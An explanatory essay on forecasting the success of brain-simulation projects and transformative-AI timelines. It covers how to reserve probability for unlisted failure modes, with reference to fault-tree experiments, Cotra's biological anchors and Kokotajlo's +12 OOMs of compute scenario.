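If the emulation ran at one to five times human speed, an hour's worth of human work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, which is 40 to 200 times the $200 an hour that the memo assumes for a senior professional. The same processors could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. The memo calls such comparisons rough, and better methods could reduce the computation an emulation needs, but emulation would have to close the gap while ordinary AI was also improving.

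The memo's best case for emulation is a world that agrees to stop developing AI further, and its author gives about a 1% chance that this happens and that emulations are useful in it. Like the table above, the 1% is a product of several guesses, so the multiple-stage objection applies to it too. Even then, the emulation has to arrive before the agreement collapses. If the chance of collapse is a constant h per month and the emulation takes T months, the agreement lasts long enough with a probability of:

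e^(−hT)

For an agreement that lasts 12 months on average and an emulation that takes 12 months, this is about 37%. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation now would bring it forward by only about 0.3 months. At best, that would raise the chance of finishing in time by:

0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9 percentage points

Some critics of emulation research think it would help other approaches to AI. Long before anyone could emulate a whole brain, researchers would understand parts of how it learns, and AI companies could use what they found. On this view, the more progress the project makes, the more likely other AI is to overtake it. The memo estimates that this effect would be small, with the same $100 million bringing general AI forward by about a day.

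Shah asked Helm-Burger why ordinary neural networks wouldn't reach general intelligence first if simulated brains need more computing. Helm-Burger answered that his claim was about a world in which ordinary networks had been tried and had failed. In that world, a brain simulation has more time, but its chance of working may also be different, depending on why the networks failed. A simulated brain that learned from less data might still succeed if the networks had stalled for lack of training data, but it would be less likely to work if they had stalled because general intelligence is harder to build than anyone thought.

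## Allowing for failure modes nobody has listed

When Kokotajlo asked Helm-Burger to list the ways a scaled-up Blue Brain model could fail, he also asked how likely it was to fail in some way Helm-Burger had not thought of. The answer to that question is the residual probability. If L is the chance of getting past every listed failure mode, and r is the chance that an unlisted one stops the project anyway, then:

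P(success) = (1 − r) × L

The reserve matters most when the listed risks look small. Suppose r is 20%. If the listed risks alone give a 50% chance of failure, the reserve raises it to 60%. If they give a 1% chance, the reserve raises it to 21%. Nearly all of that 21% comes from unlisted causes, so studying the listed ones more closely would hardly improve the estimate. Helm-Burger's 95% chance of success implies that r is at most 5%, and it can be that high only if every risk he could have named was zero.

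### Shah's argument from unknown details

Shah's objection to Neuromorph is in effect an argument for a large r, since he expected many obstacles that people would find only by trying. Answering his examples therefore helps very little. Suppose a project depends on 50 details, and each has an independent 5% chance of defeating it. The chance of success is:

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 7.7%

If Kokotajlo had settled five of them for good, 45 would remain:

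0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 9.9%

Solving five problems in practice might raise the odds further, because it would suggest that the remaining ones are easier too, but Kokotajlo could offer only arguments. Shah said that an armchair argument about something this complex usually changes his view only slightly, and that cleverer arguments change it less.

Applied without limit, this reasoning would also lead us to dismiss projects that succeeded, such as the Human Genome Project and the map of the fly brain, which involved many details that nobody could have settled in advance. Kokotajlo made a similar point about the other projects in his thought experiment when he asked what positive reason Shah had to think that a trillion times more computing power and a few years wouldn't be enough to work out the details. Shah answered that people rarely design things much better than evolution does, and that reproducing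 what evolution made might take even more computing power than that.

Shah's argument therefore needs a value for r, which should depend on the project. Many surprises only cause delay and expense, so r should count only those that would defeat the project. It should also be larger where researchers have less experience. The teams that mapped the fly could build on a worm map from 1986, but nobody has yet made a simulated worm that does everything a real one does. Researchers can also check a wiring map against the images within days, while a fault in a plasticity rule might show only after months of simulated learning. These are good reasons to use a larger r for a brain simulation than for a brain map, but not to treat failure as certain.

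### What people leave out

People tend to reserve too little probability for unlisted causes, even when they are told that a list is incomplete. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this in *Fault Trees* with a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) give the numbers in a later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears*. They asked college students to think of 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the car wouldn't start, and to divide the 100 among the branches of the diagram.

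The full diagram had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh branch covered "all other problems". Two more groups saw a diagram with three of the named branches removed. Every group read in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

Students who saw the full diagram gave 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to all other problems. For students who saw a diagram without those three named branches, "all other problems" should therefore have received:

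19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 + 7.8 = 46.8%

When people saw a fault tree for a car that won't start with some branches removed, they assigned 14% of failures to "all other problems". They gave most of the removed branches' share to the branches still shown. The battery, for example, got 43.2%, compared with 26.4% on the full tree.

| Group | Branches removed | "All other problems" should have received | It received |
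|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 car mechanics | starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average and still gave the last branch only half of what they should have. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought cars were less likely to fail to start. So a short list can make a project look safer, as well as focusing attention on the failures it names.

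Slovic and colleagues compared the groups with one another rather than with records of real breakdowns, so the results show that people's estimates depend on the diagram but don't show that the estimates from the full diagram were right. The researchers also removed branches covering 38 to 53% of the failures, and a list with fewer omissions would need a smaller correction. Subject to those limits, people should have given "all other problems" two to three times as much as they did. A forecaster whose first guess for r is 10% might therefore try 20 to 30%.

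A later experiment, *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested whether people don't think of causes they aren't shown, are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust the designer to have included everything important. The first explanation had broad support, the second added to the problem when categories were unclear, and the third explained none of the effect. Failing to think of unlisted causes is a bigger problem for forecasts of brain simulation. The mechanics had presumably repaired many cars with faults in the missing branches and needed only to remember them, but nobody has watched a human-scale simulation try to learn, so forecasters have no such failures to remember.

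Tversky and Koehler proposed a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people judge the probability of a description, and two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. If s(A) is how strongly the evidence seems to support description A, the judged probability of A over its alternative B is:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Describing an event in more detail usually increases its support. Suppose "the simulation succeeds" has a support of 6 and "the simulation fails" has a support of 4, so the probability of success is 60%. A forecaster then divides failure into bad measurements, wrong parameters, a wrong learning rule and anything else, with supports of 2, 2, 3 and 1. Failure now has a total support of 8, and the probability of success falls to 6/14, or 43%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about the project.

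The effect can be large among professionals. In *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003), experienced staff at large international accounting firms judged a hypothesis about a client more than twice as likely after the researchers split it into four hypotheses that together meant the same thing.

A longer list of failure modes doesn't always give a better forecast. It reminds people of causes they had forgotten, but it can also make them overestimate the probability of the causes it names. A forecaster could therefore push the estimate for brain simulation down by dividing failure into twenty parts, or up by dividing success instead. As a check, a forecaster can divide both in about the same detail and see how far the estimate moves. If the probability of success moves between 40% and 60%, the estimate isn't precise enough for a small change in r to matter.

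People are also too confident in the estimates themselves. Slovic and colleagues report that when people set limits that should contain the true value 98% of the time, it falls outside them 20 to 50% of the time. In three experiments with two-choice questions, when people put the odds that their answer was right at 20 to 1, or about 95%, they were right 72%, 81% and 85% of the time. Those questions were about causes of death and general knowledge, so we can't use these figures to correct Helm-Burger's 95% directly, but they suggest that people who feel 95% sure are wrong more than one time in 20.

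Expertise offers limited protection against overconfidence. Seven well-known engineers predicted how high an embankment would have to be for the clay beneath it to fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the ranges did. If each range had really had a 50% chance and the errors had been independent, the probability of all seven missing would have been 0.5⁷, or less than 1%. But the engineers were judging the same clay, so one misleading feature could have led them all to the wrong answer. Agreement among several experts on brain simulation is similarly weak evidence that they have listed every obstacle, especially if they have read the same papers.

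### The chance that the argument is wrong

A forecast can also fail because the reasoning behind it contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, analyse this for very small risks, such as the risk that a particle accelerator destroys the Earth. Their point is that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

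P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The probability becomes:

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand is probably too optimistic for that chance. They cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. That range is a lower limit on the rate of serious errors, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

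For a project that someone thinks almost certain to succeed, the same correction lowers the estimate. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. Applied to a scaled-up Blue Brain model, the theory is that neurons and synapses at this level of detail are enough for intelligence, the model is the particular reconstruction, and the calculations include the computing estimate and the software. With illustrative probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 that these are good enough, the argument is sound with a probability of:

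0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 65%

If success has a 95% chance when the argument is sound and a 10% chance when it isn't, the total is:

0.95 × 0.65 + 0.10 × 0.35 ≈ 65%

Error rates found in practice support the probability for the calculations, though it may look harsh beside the rate of about one in a thousand that Ord and colleagues suggest for each simple calculation. They also report that about 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed, and that audits of spreadsheets found errors in about 88% of them. The computing estimate for half a neocortex contained at least two errors, one that a reader caught and one that left out nine tenths of the neurons. Such errors might not matter with a trillion times more computing available, but a similar error in a plasticity rule could ruin the simulation.

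No single argument can remove this doubt, because the argument itself may be flawed. A second argument helps if it would fail for different reasons. If two independent arguments each have a 35% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.35², or about 12%. For brain simulation, the first argument might be that the model includes every important part of a neuron. A simulated fly that learned new tasks would provide a second argument that didn't depend on a list of parts, and it would add much more than a second expert's opinion of the same model.

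### Four ways to size the reserve

The simplest method is to pick a fixed r by judgement and multiply. If r is 30%, the optimistic estimate of 26% for a generic brain simulation becomes:

(1 − 0.3) × 0.26 ≈ 18%

This assumes that the original estimate covered only the listed risks. A forecaster who gave learning a 70% chance because "something always goes wrong" has already included some unlisted failures and would count them twice. The method also includes no way to choose r. Some published AI timelines nevertheless reserve a fixed share this way.

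A less arbitrary method comes from the problem of species that nobody has seen yet. Sampson, in *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation*, gives the example of someone who logs the first thousand birds in a garden and finds about 30 species. Nightingales may visit occasionally even though none is among the thousand, so it would be wrong to give them a probability of zero. The estimate for all unseen species together is:

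G = N₁ / N

N is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of species that appeared exactly once. If six species appeared once, the next bird has about a 0.6% chance of belonging to a new species. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, in a paper that *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* quotes. McAllester and Schapire's *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* describes the estimate as nearly unbiased and shows how to put a confidence interval around it.

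For brain simulation, the observations would be past obstacles. If researchers had recorded 20 obstacles and five were of a kind seen only once, the next obstacle would have a 25% chance of being new. This isn't yet a probability of failure. If a project meets k obstacles and a share f of the new kinds is fatal, the reserve is:

r = 1 − (1 − G × f)ᵏ

With eight obstacles and one in ten new kinds fatal, r is about 18%.

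The method assumes that past and future obstacles come from the same population, which is doubtful when the past ones come from worms and flies. The record also leaves out late obstacles, because a project that stops at the synapses never discovers problems that would appear only after years of learning. The result also depends on how researchers sort the obstacles. Five from the worm and fly models are chemical signals outside synapses, missing electrical synapses, missing background activity, a wrongly predicted transmitter and excitatory synapses that were too strong. If each counts as its own kind, all five appeared once and G is 100%, but if the kinds are "something missing" and "something wrong", neither appeared only once and G is zero. Until researchers keep a longer record with categories fixed in advance, the method is more useful for showing how little they have sampled than for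 producing a number.

A forecaster can also count whole projects and apply Laplace's rule of succession to them. If s of n comparable projects were stopped by something that nobody had listed at the start, the estimate for the next is:

r = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

With three surprises in eight projects, r is 40%. With none in eight, it is still 10%. Both figures assume that the projects are alike. A different starting assumption about r, which favours rates near 0 or 100%, changes the formula to (s + ½) / (n + 1). Three in eight then gives 39%, but none in eight gives 5.6%. The choice of starting assumption matters most when there have been few surprises or few projects. For human-scale simulations that try to learn, n is zero, and both formulas give 50% regardless of the facts about brains.

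The last method uses the rate at which comparable work meets surprises. If a project can expect λ serious surprises and a share f of them is fatal, and the surprises are independent, then:

r = 1 − e^(−λ × f)

In Minnick and colleagues' untrained fly model, eight of the 15 pathways failed. Suppose a human-scale project had ten parts that nobody had tested together, and half of them produced a surprise. The expected number of surprises, λ, would then be 5. If one surprise in ten is fatal, the risk of at least one fatal surprise, r, is 39%. If one in fifty is fatal, r is about 10%. Helm-Burger's estimate allows an r of only 5%, which would require that no more than about one surprise in a hundred be fatal.

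The fly results are much better evidence about λ than about f. The failed escape jump wasn't fatal because the researchers could add the missing connection by hand, but in a human brain they might not know what to add. In mature fields, people can count failures instead of making such guesses. Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when its reservoir is first filled, although engineers typically didn't calculate a failure probability for a new dam. Brain simulation has no such record, and a reserve as small as 1 in 300 would be hard to defend.

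### When several routes share an obstacle

A common-cause failure may itself be unlisted, and it limits how much extra routes can help. If five independent routes each fail half the time, they all fail with a probability of:

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

Now add a 10% chance of an obstacle that would defeat all five:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 13%

The shared obstacle lowers the chance that at least one of the five routes works from 97% to 87%. Adding more routes barely helps. With ten, the chance that they all fail independently drops to about 0.1%, but the total chance of failure stays just above 10%. To be 95% confident that at least one of the five will work, a forecaster would have to put the probability of the shared obstacle below 2%.

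The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama shows how easily designers can miss a failure mode. The plant had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. As Slovic and colleagues describe, the cables that controlled its safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five. An analysis that assumed the systems would fail independently would have put the chance of losing them all at once far too low.

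The routes to a brain simulation could share an unlisted obstacle, for example if they all relied on textbooks and software that contain the same mistaken idea about neurons. A forecaster should therefore split the probability reserved for unlisted failures into a part for each route and a part that they share. The shared part deserves more attention, because pursuing more routes can't reduce it.

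### Unlisted ways of succeeding

Nobody can list every way to succeed either. Researchers may invent a method that gets round an obstacle on the list. A forecaster who thought that neurons' properties had to come from measurement, for example, would have missed what Lappalainen and colleagues later did with the fly's visual system, where training on a task supplied many of the unknown values. If u is the chance that such a method rescues a project that the listed failures would have stopped, the estimate becomes:

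P(success) = (1 − r) × L + u × (1 − L)

The two corrections cancel when u = r × L / (1 − L). The table shows what this takes when r is 30%.

| Estimate from the listed risks | Loss from unlisted failures | u needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 points | 1.6% |
| 26% | 7.8 points | 10.5% |
| 50% | 15 points | 30% |
| 95% | 28.5 points | impossible |

Even a small chance of an unexpected method offsets the reserve for the pessimistic 5% estimate, so there is little reason to lower that estimate further. Unexpected methods could add at most 5 points to Helm-Burger's 95%, which is too little to offset the reserve. As Ord and colleagues point out, doubt about an argument tends to raise very low estimates and lower very high ones.

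In the middle of the range, the balance depends on what the forecast covers. For a single project with a fixed design, u should normally be smaller than r, because an unexpected obstacle at any stage can stop the whole project, while an unexpected method usually helps with only one stage. For Helm-Burger's claim, u is close to zero because the claim was about existing models and allowed no time to improve them. If the question is whether anyone will ever build a generally intelligent brain simulation, researchers have decades to find new methods and can learn from each failure, so many obstacles that would stop a particular project only cause delays.

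The same reasoning applies to critics who hold that no computer could do what a brain does. Their argument rules out success only if it is sound. If there is a 20% chance that it is flawed, and simulation would have a 10% chance of working in that case, they should still give simulation a 2% chance of working.

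## How compute-based forecasts handle unidentified failure modes

Several well-known forecasts of transformative AI start from an estimate of how much computation it would take to train such a system. The forecasters then estimate when somebody could afford that much computation, and some reserve an explicit share of probability for the first estimate being wrong. These forecasts cover AI in general, but they matter for brain simulation because they use the brain as a yardstick and because Kokotajlo's version counts a brain simulation among the possible routes.

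### From computation to a date

The forecaster begins with a probability distribution over C, the computation that training would need with today's methods. It usually covers many orders of magnitude. The second part is a projection of what a project could afford in each year t:

A(t) = B(t) × E(t) × G(t)

B is the largest budget anyone would spend on one training run, E is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and G is the factor by which algorithms have become more efficient since the starting year. An algorithm that halves the computation a task needs counts the same as a computer twice as fast, so forecasters call the total "effective compute". The probability of transformative AI by year t is the probability that C is at most A(t).

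If extra computing can overcome a failure mode, the forecaster can account for it by raising C. This structure has no natural place for obstacles that computing can't overcome, such as missing data, so the forecaster can only put them at the far end of the distribution, as though they required more FLOP than anyone will ever have.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The most influential forecast of this kind came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, warned that her estimates were "very much in flux". She took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing one. There are several defensible answers, which she called biological anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 summary, gives these figures:

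| Anchor | Basis | Typical FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | a network as powerful as a brain, with quick feedback | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | the same, with slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | the same, with very slow feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% |
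| Genome | as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | all computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | – | 10% |

The horizon is roughly how much of a system's experience is needed to determine whether a small change improved it. The short range runs up to about 17 minutes of experience, the medium range up to 12 days and the long range up to 32 years. Training with a long horizon takes more computation in total because each lesson takes more.

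The weights on the anchors add up to 90%, which leaves 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low. Kokotajlo's post implies that the weights for the short and long horizons are swapped, at 20% and 15% respectively. Swapping them doesn't change the 10%, but it moves 5 percentage points of probability between compute estimates about five orders of magnitude apart.

The lifetime anchor is much higher than a simple multiplication suggests. With Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, 32 years comes to:

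10¹⁵ × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

By 2022 Google had trained a language model, PaLM, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it was not transformative. Epoch AI starts from 10²⁷ FLOP and considers even that too low, partly because human-made things are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.

The economist David Roodman objected to how Cotra combined the anchors. A reply to him in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* explains each anchor's weight as the probability that the first achievable transformative AI will look like that anchor. The short-horizon and long-horizon anchors can't both describe that system, so multiplying them would be meaningless. On this reading, the remaining 10% is the probability that the first such system looks like none of the six anchors.

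Whether 10% is enough depends partly on whether the highest anchor, evolution, is really an upper limit. Some readers treat it as one because a project that repeated everything evolution did should get the same result. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* disputes this because the anchor counts only the computation inside nervous systems, and a simulated animal also needs a world to live in. Text or a simple video game takes almost no compute to run, but a world rich enough for intelligence to evolve in might take far more than the brains. Neuromorph's budget also leaves out its virtual environment.

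### What the reserve does to the dates

If a forecaster reserves a share r for "more than any of these", the overall median falls at a later percentile q of the remaining distribution:

q = 0.5 / (1 − r)

Reserving 10% of the probability for unidentified failure modes moves the median date to the 56th percentile of the original forecast, and reserving 30% moves it to the 71st. Reserving more than half leaves the forecast with no median date.

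The number of years this adds depends on the spread of the distribution. Suppose the remaining probability follows a bell curve in orders of magnitude of compute, with a standard deviation of four. A 10% reserve then raises the median requirement by 0.6 orders of magnitude, and a 30% reserve raises it by 2.3. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the larger reserve delays the median by about four years. This delay is small for such a large reserve because the median marks only when the forecast passes 50%.

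Cotra's published probabilities show the effect better. The middle column of the table gives her figures as Epoch AI reports them. The other columns rescale those figures for different reserves, assuming that the reserve adds no probability of arrival by 2100.

| Transformative AI before | No reserve | 10% reserve (Cotra) | 30% reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 9% | 8% | 6% |
| 2050 | 52% | 47% | 37% |
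| 2100 | 87% | 78% | 61% |

A larger reserve lowers every row by the same proportion, so the loss in percentage points is greatest in the last row, where the probability is highest. For the next few years, forecasts with a 10% reserve and a 30% reserve differ little. With 10% reserved, the forecast cannot exceed 90% for any date.

Cotra also raised two caveats that her reserve doesn't cover, but she didn't put numbers on them. She thought the model gave too much probability to early dates, because unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation could cause delays. She also thought it gave too little to late dates, because by then researchers would probably have found routes that don't depend on scaling up the methods of 2020. These are the unlisted failures and unlisted successes described in the previous section.

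### A trillion times more computing power

Kokotajlo spent months varying the settings of Cotra's model to see which mattered most. He disagreed with her most about how much computation transformative AI would need. She estimated an even chance that about a trillion times (12 orders of magnitude) more computation than the largest training runs of 2020 would be enough.

He wrote *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* to let people argue about that number without learning the whole model. In his scenario, computers become a trillion times faster in 2016, and he asks what AI researchers could build over the next five years. A project that used 10²³ FLOP in reality can now use 10³⁵. Memory and bandwidth grow to match, which removes the bottlenecks that limit real brain simulations. He proposed five research programmes:

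- OmegaStar is a game-playing network the size of a human brain. It trains on about 30,000 video games and also learns to predict text, images and video.
- Amp(GPT-7) is a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters, almost six orders of magnitude more than GPT-3, which works through a large library of programs that call the model.
- Crystal Nights repeats evolution with simulated creatures.
- Skunkworks uses detailed engineering simulations to search for new designs.
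- Neuromorph searches over simulated brains.

Kokotajlo's answer was a 90% chance that at least one of these, or something else people would build, would be transformative. His inside view, the estimate he reached from his own reasoning alone, was 99%. The gap amounts to a reserve of:

1 − 0.90 / 0.99 ≈ 9%

The 9% covered everything he might have missed across all five programmes combined. Most of it had to be for obstacles they shared, because five unrelated failures would rarely happen at once.

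One reviewer on LessWrong liked the question but not the examples, which described the size of each project without explaining what it would be able to do or how the computing would produce those abilities. The reviewer thought one sentence listing the five fields to scale up would have served almost as well. Kokotajlo accepted that he had hardly argued in the post that the systems would be transformative. He said he expected the measured trends in AI performance to continue and new abilities to appear, as they had with earlier increases in scale. That is a reasonable argument for the first two programmes, but nobody had measured a comparable trend for Neuromorph.

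The reviewer also pointed out that imagining a technology and then asking what it would cost implicitly assumes that building it would be a sensible use of the money. Fixing the budget first, as Kokotajlo did, shows what else could be done with it. Brain simulation compares poorly with the alternatives because the same 10³⁵ FLOP could be used on a network that already learns.

### The revised estimate, line by line

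On 18 April 2021, seven weeks after publishing the post, Kokotajlo described how a trillion times more computing power might not be enough. He had spoken to people who gave lower answers than his.

| Way of failing | Allowance |
|---|---|
| Bigger models stop improving as expected | 20% chance, but other programmes may still work |
| Important tasks need very long training horizons | 10% |
| Unknown unknowns, including a shortage of data | 5% |
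| His own bias | nothing |
| **Chance that it is enough** | **about 80%** |

The total depends on how much the first line really costs. Kokotajlo gave a 20% chance that scaling would level off, and tentatively an 80% chance that this would defeat Amp(GPT-7) and similar projects:

0.2 × 0.8 = 16%

If the whole 16% counted as failure, the answer would be:

0.84 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 72%

To get about 80%, failed scaling must cost only about 5%:

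0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 81%

So the forecast requires another approach to succeed in about two thirds of the cases where scaling fails. He thought trends in language models hardly affected Crystal Nights, Skunkworks and Neuromorph, so these three have to account for most of those successes. Brain simulation therefore serves in the forecast as a backup in case scaling fails.

Neuromorph adds little to the forecast as a backup for scaling. Suppose it has a 50% chance of working when scaling fails, independently of the other programmes. Removing it would double the reduction for failed scaling to 10%, and the total probability would drop from 81% to 77%. Someone who thinks Neuromorph is nearly hopeless can therefore still accept most of Kokotajlo's forecast. He later agreed that Neuromorph and Skunkworks were less plausible than the rest and that they added some probability, "but not much".

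The 20% also answers a slightly different question. Kokotajlo chose it for scaling that levels off within the next six orders of magnitude, because those were the ones that mattered for his dates. The trend has twice as far to go before it reaches 12. If the risk is the same for each order of magnitude, the chance that scaling fails somewhere along the way is:

1 − 0.8² = 36%

With the same chances of rescue, failed scaling would then account for a loss of about 9%, and the total would be 78%. This is still close to his answer, so the sum is reasonably robust.

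Long horizons would defeat the whole scenario only if they were a problem for simulated brains and evolved creatures as well as for ordinary networks. The 10% is therefore the probability that this one problem blocks all three approaches. A child's brain seems to learn from a few decades of experience, but it starts with what evolution gave it. A project that had to discover this inheritance by search would face long horizons again.

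The revision shifted probability from unlisted failures to listed ones. In March, Kokotajlo's inside view was 1% for the failures he had thought of and about 9% for all others. In April, it was about 15% for the two named obstacles and 5% for unlisted failures. The 9% he set aside in March was therefore too small to cover the obstacles he took seriously seven weeks later. This isn't a clean test, because long horizons were already in Cotra's report and Kokotajlo had given them little weight. But it resembles the experiment with the diagram of car faults, in which people gave a cause much more probability when the diagram showed it.

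Five per cent also looks low for what it has to cover. Data shortages alone could hold up several of the programmes. One commenter on the post, who worked in aerospace, said that problems such as how fuel sloshes about in zero gravity are often limited by a lack of good experimental data, which faster computers don't supply. Brain simulation has the same difficulty with plasticity rules, receptors and ion channels. If Kokotajlo had tripled the reserve to 15%, his answer would have been:

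0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 73%

He was right not to give bias a separate line, since it could distort any of the other numbers in either direction. But leaving it out does not correct for it, and by his own figures every correction so far had been downward.

### Delay and lost probability

Kokotajlo preferred to treat some obstacles, such as a shortage of data or industrial capacity, as adding a few years to the forecast instead of lowering the chance of success. If F(t) is the original probability of success by year t, a delay of d years and a loss of r change it to:

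F_new(t) = (1 − r) × F(t − d)

A delay shifts the whole probability curve later, while a loss lowers the probability at every date. *Biological Anchors*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives Cotra's results as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. A three-year delay would move the first two dates to 2034 and 2055 and hardly change the probability by 2100. A 30% loss would lower the three probabilities to 7%, 35% and about 55%.

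To call an obstacle a delay is to assume that somebody will remove it within a limited time. This is reasonable when the remedy is known, as with a shortage of chip factories or power stations. The missing escape-jump connection in Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly was also a short delay. A plasticity rule that nobody can measure in living human tissue is harder to classify. Researchers might work it out in five years, in fifty, or never, so a forecaster should divide it between the two terms.

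Delays also add up if researchers discover each obstacle only after fixing the previous one, so ten obstacles that each take three years to fix would take 30 years. Brain simulation is particularly prone to this, because a fault in learning may not show until the measurements and parameters are good enough for the simulation to learn at all.

The deadline also determines whether an obstacle counts as a delay or a failure. Kokotajlo's scenario gives researchers five years, so an obstacle that takes six years to remove counts as a failure there, even if in reality it would only delay success. A trillion times more computing would speed up the proofreading of a brain map but would not make the microscopes run faster. Measurement obstacles should therefore lower Neuromorph's chances in the thought experiment more than its chances of ever working.

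### From 12 orders of magnitude to six

Kokotajlo used the scenario of a trillion times more computing, which nobody expected soon, only to estimate what smaller increases could do. He explained this after *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* at first took his argument to depend on such an increase happening. He reasoned that if 12 orders of magnitude would very probably be enough, then six are more likely to be enough than one would otherwise think. He raised Cotra's probability that 12 orders of magnitude would be enough from 50% to 80%, kept the rest of her distribution in proportion, and calculated a median date in the late 2030s.

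The reviewers were not persuaded, arguing that knowing how to make a thing for 10¹² dollars is no reason to think it can be made for 10⁶. Kokotajlo compared the problem to guessing how much steel a new bridge will need. Someone who knows nothing about bridges might consider anything from 10² to 10⁹ tons. If they then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, they should rule out the highest values and spread that probability over all the lower ones, including 10² and 10³.

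A commenter replied with an example using two coin tosses. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads, 2 if it lands tails and the second lands heads, and 3 if both land tails. The probabilities of these scores are 50%, 25% and 25%. You then see that the second coin landed heads, which rules out a score of 3. The tosses are independent, so the probability of a score of 1 stays at 50%, and all of the 25% from a score of 3 goes to a score of 2, which also becomes 50% likely. Spreading that 25% in proportion to the other two probabilities would wrongly give 67% and 33%.

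AI could work the same way. Suppose that success within six orders of magnitude depends on some surprisingly efficient combination of methods, while success within 12 needs only that present methods keep scaling. Evidence that present methods will keep scaling would then raise the chance for 12 and leave the chance for six almost unchanged. If the chance for six was 15% at the start and the chance for 12 rose from 50% to 80%, the new chance for six could be anywhere from 15% to:

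15% × 80 / 50 = 24%

The answer seems to lie somewhere between the two methods, as the commenter expected. The answer depends on whether the small and large projects would succeed for the same reasons.

Kokotajlo's second argument concerned the shape of the distribution. Someone who gives 80% to success within 12 orders of magnitude but only 20% to success within six has put 60% between six and 12, an average of ten percentage points per order of magnitude. Only 20% is left for everything above 12, so the curve has to fall steeply just past that point. He thought nobody knew enough to consider 11 orders of magnitude so much more likely than 13.

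The reviewers reasonably replied that if a trillion times more computing turned out not to be enough, the obstacle would probably be one that computing doesn't solve, so a further factor of ten would be unlikely to help. On this view, the probability density should fall steeply just after 12 orders of magnitude, with the remaining probability far to the right or outside the distribution altogether. An unidentified failure mode has this effect. Kokotajlo's sketch of how Carlsmith's view might look is similar, and it reserves 10% for the case in which even 50 orders of magnitude more computing would be too little with the ideas of 2020.

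Carlsmith estimated a 65% chance that 12 orders of magnitude more compute would be enough, and a 25% chance that about six would be. He was wary of the method, because someone in an earlier decade could have imagined a vast increase in computing and become just as confident. Kokotajlo answered that forecasters in earlier decades had no scaling trends to extend, and that before 2010 they would have expected only one or two orders of magnitude per decade instead of five or six. He admitted that Neuromorph did badly on this test.

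### Predictions or bounds

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected biological anchors altogether. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective, he distrusted the anchors themselves and expected a change of method that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not represent. Similarly, an engineer in 1900 could not have built an aeroplane by spending more on existing methods, but by 1920 building one was routine. Yudkowsky also thought that if the current approach would succeed only in the 2050s, people would find a better one first, so he expected AI sooner than Cotra did.

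In the previous section's terms, he was arguing for a large u, the chance that an unlisted method succeeds. But distrusting the anchors could also justify a larger r. If the brain's computation is a poor guide to how much AI needs, the true amount could be far above the anchors as well as far below them.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, defended a more modest use of the method. In a follow-up to *Forecasting transformative AI* on his blog, Cold Takes, he described the anchors as being about "bounding, not pinpointing". He argued that if prices and efficiency improve as Cotra assumed, even the highest computing requirements will probably become affordable this century. The world would then go from having too little computing power for a human-sized model to having more than enough even by quite conservative estimates. If algorithms or training methods became the new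 bottleneck, people would have strong incentives and several decades to deal with it.

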